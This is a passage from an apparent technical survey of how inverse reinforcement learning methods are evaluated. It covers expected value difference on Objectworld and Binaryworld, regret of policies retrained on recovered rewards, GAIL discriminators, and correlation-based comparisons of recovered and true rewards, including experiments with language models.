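Arora and Doshi recommend a closely related measure, *inverse learning error*, $\lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} \rVert_p$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and both value functions use the true reward. The norm combines the gaps at all states into one number, which is their sum when $p = 1$ and the largest gap when $p = \infty$. If the gap is 1 in every cell of a 1,024-cell grid, the error is 1,024 with $p = 1$, 32 with $p = 2$ (the Euclidean norm) and 1 with $p = \infty$.

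Inverse learning error compares the learner's policy with the expert's, while EVD compares it with the best possible policy. This makes no difference if the expert is optimal. But a softmax expert in the example gets only 17.4 from A, so a learner that finds the optimal policy has an EVD of zero and an inverse learning error of about 0.6, because it does better than the expert.

### Objectworld and the experiments of 2011

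Later papers largely follow the form of the score used in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011). The paper introduces GPIRL, an algorithm designed to learn rewards that are not weighted sums of features. GPIRL models the reward as a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which states with similar features tend to get similar rewards, and learns from the demonstrations which features matter.

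They computed EVD with the optimal deterministic policy for each learned reward, even though most of their demonstrations came from a softmax expert. They did this to be fair to the competing algorithms that look for a reward under which the expert is better than every alternative by a margin. Those algorithms don't assume the softmax model, so scoring them on softmax policies would have put them at a disadvantage.

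The test environment, Objectworld, is a grid with randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay, and 30% of the time it moves in a different random direction. A cell's true reward is positive if it lies within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of one with outer colour 2. It is negative if only the first condition holds, and zero otherwise. Inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors.

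The algorithms receive the distance to the nearest object of each kind, either as a continuous number or as yes-or-no features such as "closer than 5 cells". No weighted sum of the two relevant yes-or-no features can express this reward, because the first feature alone lowers it, the second alone leaves it unchanged, and both together raise it.

The main test used a grid of 32 by 32 cells and two colours. The algorithms received between 4 and 128 example paths of 8 steps each, so they observed between 32 and 1,024 actions in a grid of 1,024 cells. Levine and colleagues scored each learned reward in the environment where the demonstrations took place and in four new random layouts. They repeated every test eight times with different random environments.

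The new layouts test whether the reward depends on the right features, which the original layout can't test. A reward that only lists good cells can have an EVD of zero in the layout where the algorithm learned it, but be useless once the objects move. The actions still work as before, so this is a much milder test than changing the dynamics.

With 16 or more examples, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, and it kept this up as the number of colours rose to 12 (with 32 examples). The others improved with more data but stayed behind:

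- *MaxEnt*, which assumes a softmax expert and a linear reward, could not represent the true reward. A variant that favours using few features did somewhat better. Continuous features made the problem worse, because the reward is even less linear in them.
- *FIRL*, which builds new features by combining the given ones, can represent nonlinear rewards but assumes an optimal expert. In one example it returned an overly complicated reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal. Levine and colleagues think the suboptimal demonstrations probably explain its scores.
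- Several older margin-based methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, did consistently worse than these.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they would expect MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL if the reward were linear in the features. The experiment is good evidence that a flexible reward model helps when the reward is nonlinear, but it doesn't show that GPIRL is the better algorithm overall.

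The second environment, a simulated three-lane highway, shows how much testing on new layouts can matter. The true reward favours driving as fast as possible, but not at more than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. On the original highways, with yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly ahead of the other methods, but on new highways it was far ahead. The other methods had learned rewards that produced reasonable driving on the original highways but depended on the wrong features.

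They also ran the highway test with human drivers who were trying to carry out this policy. This avoids the problem Abbeel and Ng had with their driving styles, because the researchers fixed the reward before anyone drove to it. GPIRL again did better than the other methods and scored about as well as it had with synthetic demonstrations. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the softmax model describes human mistakes reasonably well. But using this score means assuming that the drivers pursued only the stated goal, and people following instructions in a simulator may make simpler mistakes than people pursuing their own goals.

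### Neural networks and Binaryworld

Levine and colleagues also published their full result tables and MATLAB code, which probably helped both the score and the environments spread. Jin and colleagues, for example, used this code to run all the competing methods in their Objectworld test.

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) describe EVD as their principal metric, "in line with related works". Their algorithm, DeepIRL, keeps the MaxEnt model of the expert but computes the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. To produce imperfect demonstrations, they sampled from the optimal policy and made 30% of the actions random. On Objectworld, GPIRL needed only a few demonstrations to find a good reward, and DeepIRL matched it when given more. DeepIRL also overfit slightly more as the number of distracting colours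 grew.

They then built an environment that would be difficult for GPIRL. In Binaryworld, every cell is randomly red or blue, and a cell's features are the nine colours in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Of the 512 possible blocks, 126 have a positive reward and 126 a negative one. Repainting a single cell can turn one kind into the other, which violates GPIRL's assumption that similar features mean similar rewards.

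On Binaryworld, DeepIRL did better than GPIRL, both on the original grids and on new ones. GPIRL often got the reward right only for blocks that appeared in the demonstrations, so it needed many more examples. A third method, which describes rewards by logical combinations of features, had done about as well as GPIRL on Objectworld in earlier work by its inventors, but it did poorly on Binaryworld because it would have needed a separate combination for each of the 512 blocks.

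The same algorithms rank differently in Objectworld and Binaryworld. Researchers introduced each environment with an algorithm suited to it, and a low EVD partly reflects how well an algorithm's assumptions about the reward fit the environment.

Jin and colleagues later ran Binaryworld with a model that stacks several Gaussian processes to learn a new set of features first. They found that GPIRL was satisfactory on the original grids and that their own method clearly outperformed it only on new ones. The highway results showed the same pattern. When a paper reports scores for both original and new layouts, I would give more weight to the new-layout score.

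### How papers of 2026 use the score

Objectworld and EVD are still in use fifteen years later. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that decreases as a state's features get farther from a learned point, with distance measured in a curved space. The researchers test it on 32 by 32 Objectworld grids with 50 objects, repeat each condition 16 times, and also score the learned rewards in four held-out layouts. Unlike Levine and colleagues, they report EVD for both deterministic and softmax policies. The more strongly curved of the two versions they tried on Objectworld has the lowest EVD in all these conditions once there are enough examples, and it also performs best as the grid becomes more crowded.

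The comparison includes MaxEnt and DeepIRL but not GPIRL, which was the strongest method on this benchmark in 2011 and needed less data than DeepIRL in 2015. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the new reward model improves on GPIRL's.

Older results can't fill the gap, because "Objectworld" differs slightly from paper to paper. For instance, Jin and colleagues give a positive reward within 1 step of a red dot and 3 steps of a blue one, while the 2011 rule uses distances of 2 and 3. The error bands also differ, because Levine and colleagues shade the standard error and Jin and colleagues shade the standard deviation, which is almost three times as wide for eight repeats.

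Some newer algorithms return a probability distribution over rewards, so the evaluator has to decide which policy to score. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) considers both policies based on the distribution's average and risk-sensitive policies that account for its spread. A risk-sensitive policy may give up some expected return to avoid very bad outcomes, and a score based only on expected return would penalize it for doing so.

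### Differences that leave the score unchanged

EVD depends on the recovered reward only through the policy that a perfect planner derives from it. Changes to the reward that preserve this policy, including the rescaling and shaping described earlier, don't affect the score, which is often what an evaluator wants. But EVD also doesn't detect some changes that matter to others. In the earlier three-button example, swapping the rewards of the two worse buttons leaves the EVD at zero, even though the swap can mislead an imperfectly trained agent.

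A low EVD is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the true reward. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020), which also uses Objectworld as a benchmark, derives a system of linear equations for the rewards in each state and describes it as a way to recover the true reward exactly. But each equation only relates an action's reward to the average reward of the other actions in that state, so adding the same number to every action's reward in a state gives another solution. Cao and colleagues found the same freedom to choose one number per state. A perfect EVD would not show which solution the algorithm had picked.

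Constant rewards cause a different problem. They make every policy optimal, so "the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward" no longer identifies a single policy. In the example with two rooms, staying and walking tie under a constant reward. If the code picks walking, the EVD is 0, and an uninformative reward gets a perfect score. If the code picks staying, the EVD is 8, and if it chooses between the two with equal probability at each step, the EVD is 0.7. A standard routine for finding the maximum returns the first of several tied actions, so the score can depend on the order in which the code lists them.

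Ties between optimal policies also make the score jump. Shrinking the true reward to a billionth of its size leaves the EVD at zero because the best policy stays the same, but shrinking it to zero makes every policy optimal, so the score can fall anywhere between the best and the worst. Very close to zero, the choice of policy may depend on rounding errors. An evaluator can avoid arbitrary tie-breaking by scoring the worst of the tied policies, which gives the constant reward a score of 8. Softmax policies also avoid it, because each reward has exactly one, but they make the score depend on the reward's scale.

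### Comparing behaviour instead of value

Without a true reward, as with most human data, researchers can compare the learned policy with the expert's behaviour instead. (Under some assumptions it is also possible to bound the EVD.)

The simplest measure, the share of matching actions, counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a corridor of 100 cells leads to the only reward, and a policy steps forward in every cell except one near the end, where it steps backward. The policy matches the right action in 99% of cells, but an agent that starts at the entrance never reaches the reward because it turns back every time it gets to that cell.

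A learner can also match few of the expert's actions and lose no value. On an open 10 by 10 grid with the goal in the north-east corner, going north first and going east first are equally quick. If the expert always goes north first and the learner always goes east first, they disagree in 81 of the 99 cells outside the goal, a match of 18%, but the learner's EVD is zero.

Even the best policy can't match every action demonstrated by a softmax expert. In the earlier example with buttons L and R, the expert presses L 73% of the time. The best policy always presses L, so it agrees with only 73% of the demonstrated presses.

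A measure that uses the probabilities themselves is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the expert visits:

$$\sum_s \mu_E(s) \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\mu_E(s)$ is the share of the expert's time spent in state $s$. It is zero only if the two policies agree wherever the expert goes. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable amounts to maximising a weighted sum of $\log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$, which is the only part of this formula that depends on the reward. For algorithms of that kind, the divergence on the training data is just the training objective under another name, so it is informative only on demonstrations that the algorithm hasn't seen.

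Divergence and EVD can rank two rewards in opposite orders. In the button example, suppose one algorithm returns the true reward multiplied by 10 and another returns a constant. The first reward's softmax policy presses L almost always, and its divergence from the expert is about 2.1. The constant reward's policy chooses each button with equal probability, and its divergence is 0.11. By divergence, the constant reward describes the expert far better, but a planner with the first reward loses nothing, while choosing at random forgoes half of the attainable reward.

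Recovered rewards can also be judged by the distance between simulated and real paths. Rusu and colleagues did this in part of their study, using the recorded movements of visitors to a ceramics gallery, where nobody knows the true reward. They trained on 18 paths and tested on 4, running each learned policy ten times from a visitor's starting point. They measured the distance between the simulated and real visitor in two ways, as an average over the whole path and at the end. The model with the lowest EVD on Objectworld also did best on both measures.

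The second score is easy to satisfy in this gallery because all the visitors in the analysis return to where they started, so a simulated visitor who never moved would end up in the right place. That policy would do badly on average distance. But average distance, like action matching, also penalizes a simulated visitor who walks around the other side of a display case, even though that route may be just as faithful to what the real visitor wanted to see.

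## Regret of a policy retrained on the recovered reward

Some environments are too large for value iteration, such as a simulated robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. In these, evaluators freeze the recovered reward, train a new policy on it with reinforcement learning, and measure that policy's average true return. The *regret* is the best attainable average true return minus the policy's.

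Training usually adjusts a neural network in small steps towards actions that earned more reward than expected. The result depends on the network's random initial weights, settings such as the step size, and how long training runs. A policy can therefore score badly because the recovered reward is wrong or because training went badly.

### Splitting the regret into two parts

Write $\tilde\pi_{\hat r}$ for the policy that training on the recovered reward actually produces, and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ for the policy that perfect training would produce. Adding and subtracting the true value of $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ gives

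$$V_r^{\pi^*_r} - V_r^{\tilde\pi_{\hat r}} = \underbrace{\left(V_r^{\pi^*_r} - V_r^{\pi^*_{\hat r}}\right)}_{\text{reward part}} + \underbrace{\left(V_r^{\pi^*_{\hat r}} - V_r^{\tilde\pi_{\hat r}}\right)}_{\text{optimiser part}}.$$

The reward part is the expected value difference (EVD). Unlike the EVD, the optimiser part can be negative, because a badly trained policy may do better under the true reward than a perfectly trained one.

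This happens in the earlier example with two rooms, where the recovered reward undervalues room B and a perfect planner wrongly stays in A. Suppose training starts with a policy that tosses a coin in A at every step, and gradually makes staying more likely:

| Chance of staying in A at each step | Value under the recovered reward | True value | Regret | Reward part | Optimiser part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
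| 50% | 9.1 | 17.3 | 0.7 | 8 | −7.3 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 14.2 | 3.8 | 8 | −4.2 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 8 | −0.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The policy improves under the recovered reward throughout training, but its value under the true reward falls. An evaluator who stopped training early would report a regret of 0.7 and conclude that the recovered reward was nearly right.

### Controls that separate the parts

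Without the optimal policies, an evaluator can't measure either part directly. The most useful substitute is to train another policy on the *true* reward with the same algorithm, the same settings and the same number of steps. If this control policy is $\tilde\pi_r$, the regret also splits as

$$V_r^{\pi^*_r} - V_r^{\tilde\pi_{\hat r}} = \left(V_r^{\pi^*_r} - V_r^{\tilde\pi_r}\right) + \left(V_r^{\tilde\pi_r} - V_r^{\tilde\pi_{\hat r}}\right).$$

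The last bracket compares two trained policies, so an evaluator can measure it without knowing the best attainable value. Suppose the best attainable value is 100, the control policy gets 90, and the policy trained on the recovered reward gets 70. The regret is 30, but training on the true reward would also have produced 10 of it.

The remaining 20 isn't exactly the EVD, because one reward may be harder to learn from than the other. Potential shaping leaves the EVD at zero but can make training much faster or slower, so a policy trained on a shaped reward may do worse or better than the control.

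In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train the control with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They then rescale all returns so that the control scores 1 and a reference policy they supply in advance scores 0.

Random seeds affect measured regret both when the algorithm learns the reward and when the evaluator retrains a policy on it. If policies retrained on the same frozen reward get very different returns, the variation comes from retraining. If those policies get similar returns, but returns differ between rewards learned in separate runs, the rewards differ in quality. An evaluator who retrains fifty policies on ten rewards has still sampled only ten rewards.

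Training the policy for longer helps to interpret a low score. If the true return keeps rising, the first run was too short. If it falls, as in the table, that suggests the optimum of the recovered reward is a bad policy. The control needs to run for as long, to check that the algorithm doesn't just become unstable after many steps.

Scoring the expert under the *recovered* reward also helps distinguish a training failure from a faulty reward. If the expert scores higher than the retrained policy, training failed to find a policy as good as the expert's. If the retrained policy scores higher under the recovered reward but much lower under the true one, the recovered reward is at fault because it ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

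These checks work only if the evaluator picks the settings and stopping point without looking at the true return, because someone who kept the best policy from the table would always report 0.7.

### The policy trained alongside the reward

Many IRL algorithms produce a policy while they learn the reward, but *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains why that policy's performance can be a misleading measure of the reward. Classical algorithms solve the whole reinforcement learning problem after each reward update. Every candidate reward has to produce a good policy from scratch, so there is reason to expect that the final one will too. Newer algorithms save computation by improving the same policy a little after each reward update, which removes the reason to expect this.

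The *co-trained* policy has learned from a long sequence of rewards, not only the final one. Suppose a simulated robot falls over constantly at first, and the early rewards penalise falling. Once it can walk, the new training data contains no falls, so later updates to the reward may erase the penalty. The co-trained policy still walks, but a *retrained* policy, which starts from random weights and is trained only on the final reward, will fall over and may get no useful signal from that reward when it does.

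### Why a perfect imitator can leave a useless reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, is the clearest case. It trains a *discriminator* $D(s,a)$, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner gets reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

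Suppose the discriminator sees equally many pairs from both, and let $\rho_E(s,a)$ and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the shares of expert and learner data that consist of a given pair. Training maximises $\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$ at each pair. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

If the expert produces a pair three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.75. With the reward defined as $\log D - \log(1-D)$, the learner gets $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ for that pair, which trains it to produce the pair more often. As the learner's frequency approaches the expert's, the reward shrinks. When the learner imitates the expert perfectly, $D = 0.5$ and the reward is zero.

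Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for all states and actions. Strictly, the derivation of this value covers only state-action pairs that the expert or the learner visits, and the discriminator can output anything for the rest.

Once $D$ is constant, any reward computed from $D$ alone is constant too, so a new policy can learn nothing from it in tasks of fixed length. If falling over ends the run, a new policy trained on the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is about 0.69 per step when $D = 1/2$, would learn to stay upright as long as possible, whatever the expert was doing.

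Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the discriminator a particular structure,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is the function to keep as the reward. This discriminator also outputs 0.5 when imitation is perfect, but that now requires $f(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. So $f$ still contains information about the expert's choices, though only in the entangled form described earlier, as the expert's log-probabilities.

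GAIL is meant to recover a policy, so this is a problem only if someone treats its discriminator as a recovered reward. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), for instance, includes it as a baseline when retraining policies under changed dynamics.

### Retraining after adversarial IRL

In practice, training never quite makes the discriminator constant, so whether the final discriminator is useful as a reward is an empirical question. Sapora and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots, using an IRL method built on GAIL. They trained it with 100 expert trajectories, froze the final reward, and retrained policies in the same environment with five seeds. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the retrained policies ended with a negative true return. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well before they became good.

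Three main changes made the rewards much better for retraining:

- The discriminator keeps learning from the trajectories of all earlier policies, so it is less likely to forget what bad behaviour looks like.
- Five discriminators, each with data from its own learner, supply an averaged reward. This widens the range of states where the reward is informative.
- The learner occasionally restarts from random weights, less often as training goes on.

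Policies retrained on these rewards did significantly better, though they learned slowly on Walker and Ant. Sapora and colleagues then searched for a shaping term that speeds up learning. They evolved 64 candidates over 300 generations and scored each by how quickly a new policy gained recovered reward. This requires many partial training runs, so they recommend it only where simulation takes little compute. With the shaping term, retrained policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid.

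Since shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, this second improvement must come from the optimiser part of the regret. The first improvement is harder to attribute. Sapora and colleagues suggest that policies trained on the ordinary reward may be stuck in a local optimum, in which case the reward could be acceptable but hard to learn from. Their main comparison doesn't include the ordinary reward with an evolved shaping term, which would have helped to show whether the first improvement came from a better reward or from easier optimisation.

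Sapora and colleagues also tried an estimate of the expert's value function as the potential. With deterministic dynamics, the exact function would be ideal, because the agent would only need to look one step ahead. The estimate helped on Ant but hindered training on the other three robots. They suspect the estimate is accurate only in states the expert visits, and a new policy at first visits quite different ones.

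### Relearning failures with preference-based rewards

The most detailed study of retraining concerns rewards learned from preferences, not demonstrations. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues learn a reward from pairs of short trajectory segments, with each pair labeled to show which segment is better. A policy trained alongside the reward, the *sampler*, supplies the segments. They then freeze the reward, use it to train a new policy, the *relearner*, from random weights, and score both policies under the true reward.

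They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward favours speed and penalises effort. They learned each reward from 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step segments, and varied only the sampler's total training time, up to 8 million steps. For each training budget, they learned ten rewards and retrained five policies on each.

Samplers with larger budgets did better, but policies retrained on the rewards recovered with them did worse. Judging rewards only by the co-trained policy would have favored the ones that were worst for retraining.

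McKinney and colleagues suggest this happened because nearly all the segments collected with a budget of 8 million steps came from high-reward behaviour, while 1 million steps gave a better spread. A reward model trained on few examples of poor behaviour is a bad guide for a policy that starts at random. This resembles the forgetting that Sapora and colleagues tried to prevent by keeping old trajectories. If the explanation is right, some of the HalfCheetah failure belongs to the optimiser part, since a perfect planner wouldn't need guidance along the way.

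Their second experiment isolates the effect of the recovered reward. In a 20 by 20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates two rooms, and the true reward favours staying in one of them. They computed the relearner's softmax policy exactly, so poor training could not cause any failures. Over 20 seeds, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero.

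The samplers had rarely visited the other room, and the neural network sometimes assigned a state there that was missing from the data a higher reward than any state in the data. An exact planner steers the policy directly to such a state. Averaging five networks reduced these accidental peaks in reward, and every retrained policy then did at least as well as its sampler, although the samplers barely changed.

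Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, give a bound that shows why a few errors like these can matter. If a policy improves by $m$ under the recovered reward and runs last $H$ steps, its true improvement is at least

$$m - 2H \max_{s,a} \lvert r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) \rvert.$$

If runs last 500 steps and the recovered reward is off by at most 0.01 per step, an improvement of more than 10 under the recovered reward guarantees an improvement under the true reward. But because the guarantee depends on the largest error, one large error at a state nobody has visited can make it worthless. The guarantee is also pessimistic, because the largest error includes harmless reward shaping.

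McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments are simple and that the remedies may not work in larger ones. In a smaller grid, training the sampler for longer didn't make relearning noticeably worse, so even that effect wasn't universal.

### Longer training on a repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed a retraining check in response to these findings. Their method starts with a flawed, hand-written reward and learns a correction from preferences. The same question applies to the resulting reward, although this method isn't IRL either. In one environment, the hand-written reward for controlling a diabetic patient's insulin puts treatment costs ahead of health.

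Policies retrained on the repaired rewards with three new seeds came close to the best known performance in all three environments tested: insulin control, traffic control and pandemic policy. When training continued well past the number of steps used during the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies did as well or better, but the insulin policy eventually deteriorated.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible for someone who wants a working policy, but it means the policy's quality depends on when training stops as well as on the reward. If the deterioration isn't just PPO becoming unstable, the repaired insulin reward has a bad optimum that shorter training doesn't reach, as in the example with two rooms.

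### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers can run the standard test on a large scale with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer, then tune the language model to score highly on it. To test IRL, researchers use a known reward model as the true reward and the tuned language model as the expert, and give the IRL algorithm only text.

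Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They recovered a reward by looking for one that scores the tuned model's non-toxic outputs above the untuned model's toxic ones by a margin. Then they used it for another round of RLHF and measured toxicity over 15 seeds. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, the probability of toxic output was:

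| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on the true reward | Tuned on the recovered reward | Tuned on a poor recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71 ± 0.37% | 6.15 ± 1.02% | 16.51 ± 3.24% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16 ± 1.16% | 22.29 ± 0.55% | 23.60 ± 0.46% |

The poor rewards came from experts whose own RLHF had gone badly. For the smaller model, the good recovered reward works about as well as the true one, but the poor one makes the model worse than before tuning. The larger model's results are less informative because even the true reward lowers its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so a recovered reward has little improvement to reproduce.

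Toxicity is also a narrow measure. The training pairs already contrast toxic with non-toxic text, so the test mostly measures whether the reward has kept that distinction.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of IRL training, and found eight that separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well but differed widely in scale. Retraining on rewards that classify text equally well can produce different models, because RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and doubling the reward has the same effect as halving that penalty.

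Li and colleagues obtain a reward from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The log-probability that the tuned model gives each token would be a compatible reward for an entropy-regularised expert. But it is never positive, so a learner that maximises only the total reward does best with short responses. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that a half-trained version of the model gives the same token.

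They then use this reward to train the same tuned model further, and report how often judges prefer the result to the starting model. This tests whether the reward can improve a policy that is already good, but not whether it could train a good policy from the untuned model, which is where relearning failures would appear.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, did run that test, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Their algorithm takes one response from the tuned model (the expert) and several from the untuned one, and learns a reward that picks out the expert's response. They then trained a new policy on this reward, starting from the untuned model and using the same PPO settings that had produced the expert. The expert serves as the control because the same training produced it from the true reward.

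They repeated this for five true reward models, with three seeds each. The new policies scored 0.06 to 0.26 lower than the experts in true reward. A GPT-4 judge preferred their outputs to the experts' in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. The confidence interval clearly excludes 50% only for the lowest figure, which came from a reward model called ArmoRM-8B.

The size of the shortfall is easier to judge from their comparison of methods:

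| Policy | True reward | Share of the expert's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 2.15 | 0% |
| Imitation of the expert's outputs | 3.78 | 68% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 94% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 99% |
| Expert | 4.55 | 100% |

Beigi and colleagues report a share of 96% to 99%, slightly above the 94% calculated from these averages. Either way, the frozen reward can train a good policy from the untuned model, whereas the GAIL-style rewards on Ant could not train one from random weights. But a pretrained language model is a much easier starting point, and the penalty keeps the new policy close to that model, where the reward has plenty of data.

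Direct preference optimisation came even closer to the expert. This method treats the expert's responses as preferred to the untuned model's and adjusts the policy without learning a separate reward. Beigi and colleagues expected it to come closer, and they value their reward because they can break it into parts and inspect them.

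## Correlation and distance between the recovered and the true reward

Expected value difference (EVD) and regret both judge a recovered reward by the policy it produces. An evaluator who knows the true reward can also compare the two reward functions directly, number by number. This takes no reinforcement learning, so poor training can't affect the result, and it covers actions that no good policy would take. But two rewards can assign very different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour, so the score depends on which differences the measure ignores.

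### Norms and correlations over state-action pairs

The most literal measure is an *error norm*. The evaluator picks a distribution $D$ over the state-action pairs to compare and computes

$$\lVert r - \hat r \rVert_{p,D} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\lvert r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\rvert^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ the distance is the average error, with $p = 2$ it is the root-mean-square error, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest error. Rescaling the reward, adding a constant to it or shaping it changes the distance, which is partly why Arora and Doshi advised against using this measure.

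A milder version first subtracts the constant $c$ that minimizes $\lVert r - \hat r - c \rVert_{p,D}$. For $p = 2$, this constant is the average difference between the two rewards, and the minimized distance is the standard deviation of that difference. Adding a constant to either reward doesn't change the result, but rescaling one can.

*Pearson correlation* ignores both:

$$\rho(r, \hat r) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_D(r, \hat r)}{\sigma_D(r)\,\sigma_D(\hat r)}.$$

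*Pearson's correlation* is 1 if the recovered reward is the true one multiplied by a positive number plus a constant, −1 if the multiplier is negative, and 0 if there is no linear relation. It is undefined if either reward is constant over the compared pairs. *Spearman's rank correlation* replaces every reward by its rank before correlating, so it doesn't change under any transformation that keeps the order. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports both on the same state-action samples, using Pearson's to measure how linearly the rewards vary together and Spearman's to measure how well their orderings agree.

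The earlier two-room example shows what these measures miss. The true rewards are 1 for staying in A, 0 for walking to B and 2 for staying in B. The table weights the three pairs equally, and its last column is the EVD for a start in A with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Recovered reward | Stay in A | Walk to B | Stay in B | Root-mean-square error | Same, after best constant | Pearson | EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
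| True reward plus 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True reward times 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 1 | 0 |
| B undervalued | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 8 |
| Shaped true reward | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5.2 | 4.5 | −0.87 | 0 |

The last row comes from a potential of 10 at B and 0 at A. Shaping moves most of the reward at B to the step that leads there, without changing what a planner does. Yet the shaped reward has a correlation of −0.87 with the true reward, while the reward that makes a planner lose 8 out of 18 has a correlation of +0.87. This problem matters in practice because IRL algorithms often return a shaped version of the true reward, such as the expert's log-probabilities.

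Rank correlation gives the same two figures here. It also ignores the sizes of the rewards, which matter as well as their order because a planner adds rewards up. Suppose the algorithm had put B at 1.05 instead of 1. All three rewards would then be in the right order, and the rank correlation would be exactly 1. But under the recovered reward, B would be worth 10.5 and walking there would be worth 9.45, so the planner would still stay in A and lose 8.

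### Correlating the returns of whole runs

Because an agent aims for a high return, a natural way to compare the recovered and true rewards is to compare the returns they give. The evaluator collects a set of runs, computes each run's return under both rewards, and correlates the two lists. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this measure episode return correlation and use it as a baseline.

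The shaping terms within a run cancel except at the two ends, so shaping adds $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return of a run of $T$ steps. If all runs have the same length and share their first and last states, this amount is the same for every run and the correlation doesn't change. With random starting states, the correlation can change a lot. Gleave and colleagues compared a sparse reward with a shaped version of it in a task where an agent accelerates along a line towards the origin. They report a distance of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, even though the two rewards have identical optimal policies.

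| Change to the recovered reward | Error norm | Norm after best constant | Pearson, state-action pairs | Rank correlation, state-action pairs | Pearson, returns of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Changes | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Add a constant | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Same if runs are equally long |
| Apply another increasing function, such as the cube | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
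| Potential shaping | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same if runs share length, start and end |

Summing rewards over a run can also hide large errors in the individual steps. Suppose runs last 1,000 steps, and the true reward at each step is a level that stays constant within the run plus a random fluctuation. The standard deviation is 0.3 for the levels across runs and 1 for the fluctuations. If a recovered reward gets every run's level right but replaces the fluctuations with unrelated noise of the same size, its correlation with the true reward is only 0.08 across individual steps. The correlation between returns is 0.99, because the fluctuations and the noise mostly average out over a run.

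A high correlation is even easier to get when runs differ in length. If both rewards are positive on average, longer runs tend to have higher returns under both, even if the recovered reward is wrong in other ways.

### The 0.99 that IQ-Learn reported for Hopper

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reported a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between its learned rewards and the true rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The algorithm learns a single function $Q(s,a)$ and uses it to compute both the policy, through the softmax formula, and a reward for each transition, $\hat r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. Garg and colleagues took the high correlation as evidence that an imitation method can also serve as an IRL method.

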